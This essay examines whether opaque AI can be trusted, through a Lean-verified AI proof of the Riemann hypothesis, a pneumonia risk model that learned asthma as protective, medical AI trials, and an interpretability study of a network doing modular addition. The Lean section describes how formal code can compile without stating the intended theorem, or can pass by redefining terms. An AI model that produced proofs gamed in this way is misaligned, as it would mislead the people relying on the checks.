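Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it is meant to prove. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard counted around 38 OpenAI results, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A cheat could also keep the right wording and change a definition. If someone redefined ζ to equal 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true. To rule this out, the Lean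 community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement in that file.

The question about bugs mattered because Lean's kernel had recently had one that could have let a false proof through. So people ran other kernels, written independently and in different programming languages. Rubinstein used one of them, nanoda, to check all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) that the five theorems depend on. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on the exported proof, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere with them.

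Maier reports that some of the longest runs were still unfinished on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard was waiting for one of them. The communities had therefore declared full confidence slightly early. But on 26 November six kernels accepted a much shorter version of the proof after a five-hour run, and its theorem statements are all identical to Alpöge's.

### The lines a person has to read

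No kernel can answer Buzzard's remaining question, whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* sets out all of the roughly twenty lines a person has to read to answer it. The line that states the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib. In words, any s with ζ(s) = 0 must have real part 1/2 unless s is a negative even number or s is 1.

The clause about 1 looks odd because ζ has no value there. But functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean sets 1/0 to 0, which happens to give ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes this part of Mathlib, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll developed. The formal statement lacked the clause when Loeffler first announced it, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1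 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since the value is not 0, the clause turned out to make no difference.

The generalized statement could have gone wrong in a similar way. It covers only zeros whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. One of the functions it covers is ζ(s) × (1 − 1/2^s), and the second factor is zero at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points with real part 0. The statement would be false with "at least 0" in place of "greater than 0".

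Mistakes of this kind matter less once a proof exists, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since it might be easy to prove and would pass every mechanical check. Mathlib contains proofs that its ζ is zero at the negative even numbers, and Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. This provides some reassurance, because a wrongly defined ζ would probably not have these properties.

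There is also a way to avoid most of the definitions. By combining Alpöge's proof with earlier Lean code, one can derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. For every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the numbers that divide n is less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n)

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. Maier reports that the derivation has passed the full comparison and kernel checks. To see what it proves, one needs to understand divisors and logarithms but not complex numbers.

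### Trust without an explanation

The critics' first claim was that opaque systems are hard to trust. Claude is opaque, and so was its proof, but mathematicians trusted the theorem because they could check the proof without knowing how Claude had produced it. Nguyen's case for trusting unexplained networks relied on testing, which measures how often a system is right. Lean's kernel determines whether a particular proof is correct, so it doesn't matter how often Claude is wrong.

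This trust covers only what the kernel has checked. Three of OpenAI's October papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. Even a written proof that comes with a correct Lean proof may be wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes what Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the kernel's check of the Lean proof is no evidence that the written proof is correct.

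A critic could add that people could do without an explanation of Claude only because they had a checker they understood. People wrote the kernels and know how they work, and in two cases they have proved the kernel correct.

Such a checker needs a complete specification of a correct answer, and outside mathematics there often isn't one. "Block every message that contains the word prize" is a complete specification for the toy spam filter, but "block all spam" is not, because nobody can define spam exactly. When a chatbot gives a person's date of birth, the right answer is a fact about the world that no kernel can derive from axioms. Sometimes an answer can be checked later, as when tomorrow's temperature in Tokyo shows whether today's forecast was right, but that is too late for someone who has to decide today.

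The critics' first claim is therefore too broad. Opacity makes a system hard to trust when nobody can check its answers in some other way. This is usually true of the systems the critics worry about, such as hiring tools and software that reads road signs.

### Whether certainty is enough

Before Alpöge's release, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had argued that a computer-checked proof may answer a question without solving the problem. *After Math*, written in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof can be checked mechanically, without any understanding. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on to other experts, connect with what they already know and use to make further progress. The two usually came together in the past, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical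 proof without first having some of those ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede think that a real solution needs both.

They consider the opposite failure at least as serious, and an apparent example appeared on the same day as Alpöge's release. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. People could read and criticise Masullo's draft, but they could not be certain that the proof was correct.

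Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof, which people can read in full, that the Euler equations for frictionless fluids can produce a singularity with no outside force. The corresponding result for the Navier–Stokes equations came second. A computer finds an approximate solution, and a rigorous argument turns it into an exact one. This strategy is broadly clear, but the paper still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. All three results have Lean proofs, so Tao's ranking has little to do with how certain they are.

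De Toffoli and Duede's distinction is good, but they undervalue answers. According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that assumed only what Alpöge proved are now theorems, without anyone having had to understand the proof. But mathematicians cannot tell from a proof they haven't understood whether its method would work for other L-functions. Steiner considered the ability to generalise the mark of an explanatory proof, and it is one of the practical benefits that a bare certificate lacks.

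Mathematicians also differ in what they want from their subject. Thomas Hales started a project to formalize his own hard-to-check proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the consistency and reliability of mathematics first, "in support of science and civilization". Alpöge's proof is already a success by that standard. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) greeted the proof with "Amazing!" in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, but also keeps telling students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics is not a race to prove something first "by button pressing". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is. Torres reports that Aaronson also thought it would take years to distil the ideas.

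### Extracting a readable argument

The first attempts to understand the proof were like reading a huge program without documentation. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes a project called rh-trim, whose volunteers found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that had been missing from Lean's library. The volunteers then tried deleting everything that the final theorems did not use. This removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

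Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a new version of the proof in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the readable one has about 300,000, with explanations and a guide for readers. Jay estimated from the compact edition that a prose version might take fewer than 1,300 pages. Jay assumed that the original corresponded to 250,000 pages, and with Alpöge's corrected figure of 60,000 the same calculation gives about 310. Both estimates are rough, since compact code may need more explanation per line.

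A shorter proof is not necessarily an explanation, as the four-colour theorem showed. Formal code can also be hard to reuse. A month before Alpöge's release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that formalizing everything as quickly as possible would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

The outline of the argument is now fairly clear. It builds on a method Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats (x² has a double zero at 0), so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m. Repeated zeros therefore give a tighter upper limit on the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to such zeros. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of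 imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the proof into three steps. The first uses chains of about √x theta lifts, together with other tools from modern number theory, to give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. This limit is only slightly larger than √x and holds throughout certain ranges of x from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y arbitrarily large. The second step uses the limit to exclude zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Roughly speaking, such a zero would add a wave that swings both up and down and eventually exceeds the upper limit, so no lower limit is needed. The third step uses symmetry to exclude zeros with real part less than 1/2, since any such zero that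 matters would have a mirror image on the other side of the line, where the second step has ruled zeros out.

The last two steps use fairly familiar mathematics, and almost all the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft written with several AI models, aims to present the proof for ζ in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper limit of this kind and two further estimates. It reduces the upper limit to 13 numbered hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright, and it relies on the Lean code for some of its inputs.

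Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. The next day Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide but leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved.

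## A pneumonia risk model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, American researchers had to decide whether a neural network was safe to use on pneumonia patients. They had nothing like Lean's kernel to check its answers, only the records of earlier patients. The network predicted deaths more accurately than anything else they tried, but they rejected it because a simpler model had learned from such records that people with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia.

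### The rule and the reason for it

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) looks back on a project to estimate, before admission, each pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana had trained neural networks for the project. The paper compares models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86, and logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.77. On another set, with 14,199 patients, the networks scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

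The team also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

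Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, so Caruana and colleagues reasonably infer that the networks had too. They list ways to remove the pattern from a network without knowing how the network works, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data or deleting the asthma feature. The team rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at lower risk than they are. Amazon's engineers later had the same difficulty with their recruiting tool. The pneumonia team chose logistic regression because they could correct the asthma error by changing one weight.

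### How good care reverses the figures

To see how this can happen, suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without it come to a group of hospitals, which send most of the patients with asthma to intensive care.

| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths with ordinary care | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| Without asthma | 3 of 100 (3%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 111 of 1,000 (11.1%) |

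Asthmatics are more likely to die than other patients who get the same care. But a smaller share of them die overall, because nine in ten go to intensive care, where they get better care. A model trained on data that records asthma but not intensive care can learn only the overall death rates. None of the 46 features in the real data recorded patients' treatment. This is hidden confounding, in which a factor missing from the data distorts the apparent effect of another.

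Developers usually test a model on patients they held back from training. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. In the invented example, the asthmatics held back for testing would also have gone mostly to intensive care, and about 6.5% of them would have died. A model that predicts 6.5% for asthmatics therefore passes the test. The hospital needs to know the risk for asthmatics who get ordinary care, which is 20%, but a model that predicts 20% fails.

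Adding more patients from the same hospitals would only make the 6.5% estimate more precise, so the critics are right that scale doesn't help in this case. Records of who received which treatment would help, and so would data from hospitals with a different policy on asthma. If doctors relied on the model and gave all 1,000 asthmatics ordinary care, 200 would die instead of 65.

### A model that doctors could edit

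Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + …

Here p is the patient's chance of dying, and each f is a curve that the program learns from the data and that a doctor can inspect. The baseline is about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If everything else is average, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30%. The full model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features, such as age and cancer.

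The curve for asthma showed at once that the model had learned the old pattern. A doctor can delete the asthma term, or redraw its curve so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other 55 terms. Being editable did not make the model less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and according to Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), it matched the best of the old neural networks.

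The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than others. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The team in the 1990s had readable models but had not recognised either problem, so having a readable model does not guarantee that anyone will notice its faults. The curve for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120. No patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, because the records gave normal rates as 0.

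The model's curves showed what it had learned about asthma, but people who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics supplied the reason asthma seemed protective. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves causally, because adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the curves for the other features. The records can't show how far to raise the asthma curve, so doctors have to judge that. Their correction would probably make the model look slightly worse on held-back patients.

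This is the strongest case for the critics' second claim, that nobody can repair a network before understanding it, but it supports only a weaker version. The researchers knew how to repair the error they had found, but they needed a readable model to find the others. They could have looked for some of them without one by changing one feature at a time in each patient's record, such as "asthma: yes" to "asthma: no", and checking whether the network's prediction went up or down. This intervention on the input is practical for each of the 46 features but much less practical for every combination of them, and someone would still have to recognise which results were dangerous.

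### What counts as readable

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. Many researchers instead keep the black box and build a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that if the second model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, and if it matches only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even a second model that always matches can misdescribe how the black box works. For example, a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record may give results that correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could reproduce its predictions even though the program doesn't use race.

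Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful features. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict arrests equally well. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led to larger gains, because it helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

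The pneumonia data fit this argument well because doctors understand all 46 features. The argument is harder to apply to scans and conversations. Rudin mentions a network that judged chest X-rays partly by the word "portable" printed on them, which referred to the equipment. Rudin argues that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, but the researchers noticed it with an ordinary neural network. Nobody has a short list of rules that works as well as a system that diagnoses patients by talking to them, so Rudin's ban would not apply to such a system.

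People also mean different things by "interpretable". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings. A person may be able to work through the whole model by hand, understand each part of it, or prove that its training method will reach a single solution. The pneumonia model is only partly interpretable by these standards, because a doctor can understand each of its 56 terms but would struggle to keep them all in mind. A similar model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict which patients would soon return to hospital has more than 4,000 terms. Lipton points out that a large enough linear model can be less transparent than a small neural network.

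Lipton also asks what kind of trust a readable model is supposed to provide. People may just feel more comfortable with something they understand. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an insurance company that chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff could relate to the rules better. The pneumonia researchers had a better reason to want a readable model. In Lipton's view, people want interpretability when a model's test score doesn't measure what they care about, and the hospitals cared about what would happen to patients who went home.

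John Wentworth goes further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). A diagram in which "rain" and "sprinkler" both point to "wet sidewalk" looks easy to understand, but its mathematics would be the same if the labels were random strings. Wentworth takes interpretability to mean finding out what a model's internal quantities correspond to in the world, which a label doesn't establish. A commenter on the post objects that size also matters, because five unlabelled quantities are much easier to work out than 5,000.

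The pneumonia model partly supports Wentworth. A "heart rate" of 0 meant a normal or unmeasured one, and the "asthma" term stood for asthma together with the care asthmatics usually received. But doctors had recorded who had asthma, and without that label nobody would have seen that the model wrongly treated asthma as protective. The hidden units of a neural network don't start with a connection to anything a doctor has recorded.

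### Treatments nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations from AI when it often does without them elsewhere. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood.

Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which doctors hoped would protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that if doctors choose a less accurate model because they understand it, patients'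 health may suffer.

London thinks people blamed the pneumonia model because they wanted to know something other than what it predicted. It correctly predicted who would die given the care hospitals normally provided. A hospital could use such predictions to find patients who need more than the usual care, but not to decide who can do without it. London would limit each system to the specific task for which tests have shown it to be reliable, and would compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

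This is a good diagnosis of the mistake, and someone who had thought hard about what the records left out could have made it before training any model. The team in the 1990s, however, found the problem by reading a rule. London and Caruana agree that high accuracy on held-back patients is not enough. Caruana (2017) imagines a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and says it is still unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. London would ask for a trial instead.

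### Simulated cases, real patients and a pilot

Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* provides impressive but limited evidence that its system, MAI-DxO, is accurate. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that question a patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. In each one, a doctor or an AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

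MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these complex cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the study did not include specialists, who would normally handle such cases, and that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80%, about 1.7 times the doctors' score. The emergency result matters because a system too quick to suspect rare diseases might do well on journal cases but badly in an ordinary emergency department.

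Hidden confounding like that in the asthma case is less of a danger here, because later treatment affects whether a patient survives but not which disease the patient had to begin with. However, the diagnoses were made in a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the study did not establish any effect on patients and that Microsoft plans a study in a hospital. By London's standard, the results justify a trial of MAI-DxO but not yet its widespread use.

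In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score, and most low-scoring scans went to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists using the AI found more cancers with much less reading. That alone would not prove a benefit, since some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted the cancers that came to light between screenings, many of which screening had missed. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, in results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. This was enough to show that the AI-supported method was no worse, without explaining how the AI arrived at its scores.

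The radiologists still made the decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 is moving towards AI that acts on its own. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

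The pilot relies on checking outputs, as the Lean community does, but its checker is much weaker and it has no comparison group. It should catch common mistakes, but a serious mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of never occurring among the first 500 patients. The more important safeguard is that the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm it can do whether or not anyone understands it.

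### What a trial can miss

A trial of the pneumonia model could have revealed that it was dangerous, but only by exposing patients to the danger, whereas the rule could be read without risking anyone's life. A trial might also have missed the problem. If each half of a trial had 10,000 patients, including 1,000 with asthma, then at the invented death rates used earlier, 65 asthmatics and 999 other patients would die with usual care, a total of 1,064.

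In the other half, doctors follow the model and give all the asthmatics ordinary care, and 200 of them die. This frees 900 places in intensive care for other patients whom the model correctly rates as high-risk. If each place lowers a patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, 180 patients survive who would otherwise have died. Total deaths fall to 1,019. In a trial that compared only total deaths, the model would appear to have saved 45 lives, although three times as many asthmatics had died.

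The researchers could avoid this mistake by reporting deaths among asthmatics separately, but they would first have to suspect that asthma mattered. For rarer groups, such as pregnant women with pneumonia, even a large trial may include too few patients to detect a problem. With a readable model, researchers can see which groups may need watching.

Trials are better than reading a model at catching errors that look sensible. A doctor who reads a model will question a curve that contradicts medical knowledge, but may accept one that fits a mistaken theory, as surgeons once accepted the theory behind removing more breast tissue. Reading a model also doesn't show how doctors will use it. They may trust it too much or ignore it, and a trial measures the result in either case.

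A causal account is most useful when conditions change after a trial. Suppose a model helps doctors choose which pneumonia patients need extra care beyond the hospital's usual treatment, and a trial shows that it saves lives. Its prediction of low risk for asthmatics is correct at that hospital because they already go to intensive care. If the hospital drops that policy to save money, or another hospital without the policy adopts the model, the same prediction becomes dangerous. Doctors who know why the predicted risk is low can see the problem before any asthmatics die, but the trial result alone gives them no particular reason to look for it.

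## A small network that adds modulo 113, explained step by step

Caruana and colleagues could understand their second pneumonia model because they had designed it to be readable. Neel Nanda and colleagues instead trained an ordinary neural network and then worked out how it did its task. They chose a task so simple that the right answer for every possible input is known.

### Learning to add on a clock

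Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 11 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with the numbers from 0 to 112. If a sum reaches 113 or more, we subtract 113, so 100 + 20 is 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of the input. This one had a single layer, with 512 units after the attention step. It took two numbers and an equals sign as input and produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The numbers were given as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

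There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The team trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. After 1,400 passes through the training questions, the network had memorised the answers, but it still did badly on the test questions. Its test accuracy stayed low for thousands of passes, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report this kind of late jump from memorising to generalising, now called grokking. The jump is puzzling because a network that already gets every training question right seems to have nothing left to learn.

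### Turning numbers into waves

The algorithm Nanda and colleagues found in the network first places the numbers evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past the full circle has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k places apart instead of one. If p is the modulus and w = 2πk/p, the number a is at angle wa and has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa).

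The network first looks up these coordinates for a and b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

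For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights. The value of cos(w(a + b − c)) is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime and k is smaller than p, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so c is the right answer.

We can work through 3 + 5 modulo 7 by hand, with k = 1. The coordinates of 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and those of 5 are −0.22 and −0.97. The first two identities combine them into 0.62 and 0.78, which are the coordinates of 1, the correct answer. The table shows the score for each candidate answer at this frequency and at the other two possible with 7 numbers.

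| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding more increases its lead. The extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, because a single frequency can score a wrong answer almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990, so using both frequencies rules it out.

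### What happens without the key frequencies

The first clue to this algorithm was that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as a or b increased. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. Of the 512 units, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 with their formulas, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy stayed the same.

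They also removed frequencies from the final scores. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the error sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The error was already tiny, so the absolute improvement was small, but it suggests that the parts of the scores the algorithm leaves out don't help the network reach the right answer.

Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but their frequencies were mostly different. Removing a network's frequencies raised its error to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

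### Why the jump came late

The explanation also helped with the puzzle of grokking. Nanda and colleagues had used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training questions keep pushing it up. To see what happened before the jump, they went back through the training and measured how well the network did without its five key frequencies and how well it did with only those five.

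In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the answers and did not use the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied more and more on those frequencies, though its results on both sets of questions hardly changed. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test results finally improved, well after the network had learned to add.

According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), weight decay favours the general method because that method produces higher scores than memorising does with weights of the same overall size. This fits two other findings by Nanda and colleagues. Their networks never made the jump without weight decay or something similar, and with enough training questions, results on both sets improved together, without a delay.

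The measurements took a lot of manual work and apply only to this kind of task, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

### Right answers and their history

This explanation should satisfy a mathematician who asks why the answers come out right. Anyone can confirm that the network is right by running it on all 12,769 questions, much as a computer checked the configurations in the four-colour proof. The cosine argument adds a reason that covers every question at once. It also works for other primes, which is the kind of generality Steiner asked for in an explanatory proof.

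However, the argument is about an ideal algorithm, which the network only approximates. The other 79 units fit a single frequency less well, and 5% of the variation in the scores is unaccounted for. The argument proves that the algorithm is right, but measurements are needed to show that the network is close enough to it.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method, along with grokking, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) mentions that others have found similar wave features in large language models doing arithmetic.

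The cosine argument does not explain why training led the network to add in this way. The network could also get the training questions right by memorising the answers, and it did that first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the trigonometry explains why a compact solution exists but does not prove that training must find it quickly.

### Why training finds waves

In 2025, *Alternating Gradient Flows* said that there was still no precise theory of how the wave features emerge. It offered one for a simplified network, in which the features appear one at a time.

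He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network than Nanda's. It had 512 units and no attention, and it added modulo 23. Each unit's weights start out random but, like any list of 23 numbers, can be written as a constant plus a mixture of 11 waves. By the end of training, each unit had a single dominant wave. The dominant wave was usually one that happened to start large, with its peaks in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights already well aligned. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

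He and colleagues assumed that waves were the right way to describe the weights. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the waves from the training data. If a goes up by 1, every answer moves one place around the circle. The waves are exactly the patterns that keep their shape under this move. Therefore, the waves of different frequencies in a unit grow almost independently early in training.

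Their equations also show how a small lead becomes a large one. In the simplest case, a wave of size x grows at the rate

Cx² − λx

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Suppose C is 1, there is no weight decay, and two waves in a unit start with sizes 0.02 and 0.01. By time 49 the first has grown to 1, while the second is still just under 0.02. A twofold lead has become a fiftyfold one. If λ is 0.015 instead, the first wave grows and the second shrinks. Weight decay therefore acts as a threshold, and waves that start below it die out.

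Wang and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay on data in which 10% of the answers were random. With no weight decay, the networks memorised all the training answers, including the random ones, and got none of the test questions right. With a little, they still memorised the random answers but also learned to add. With five times as much, they learned to add without memorising the random answers, and with ten times as much they learned nothing useful.

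Both theories are idealised. They assume small starting weights, and He and colleagues' proofs mostly cover units that square their input, although their experiments used the ordinary rule of replacing negative totals with zero. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a unit does not always settle on one wave. Under the ordinary rule, a unit's total can become negative for every question. The unit then always outputs zero, so training no longer changes it. In Memana's simplest example, the stuck unit's weights are spread equally over all the frequencies.

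Memana's result is about a single unit trained without weight decay, and one unit could never learn the whole task, so the result doesn't contradict what He and colleagues found in networks with hundreds of units. It does show that modular addition alone does not force training to find clean waves. Any general theorem also has to make assumptions about the starting weights or the training method. We now have a partial answer to why training finds this solution, and it is much more complicated than the explanation of why the solution works.

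### Clocks and pizzas

Networks learn more than one algorithm for modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and found another, the "pizza", in networks that added modulo 59.

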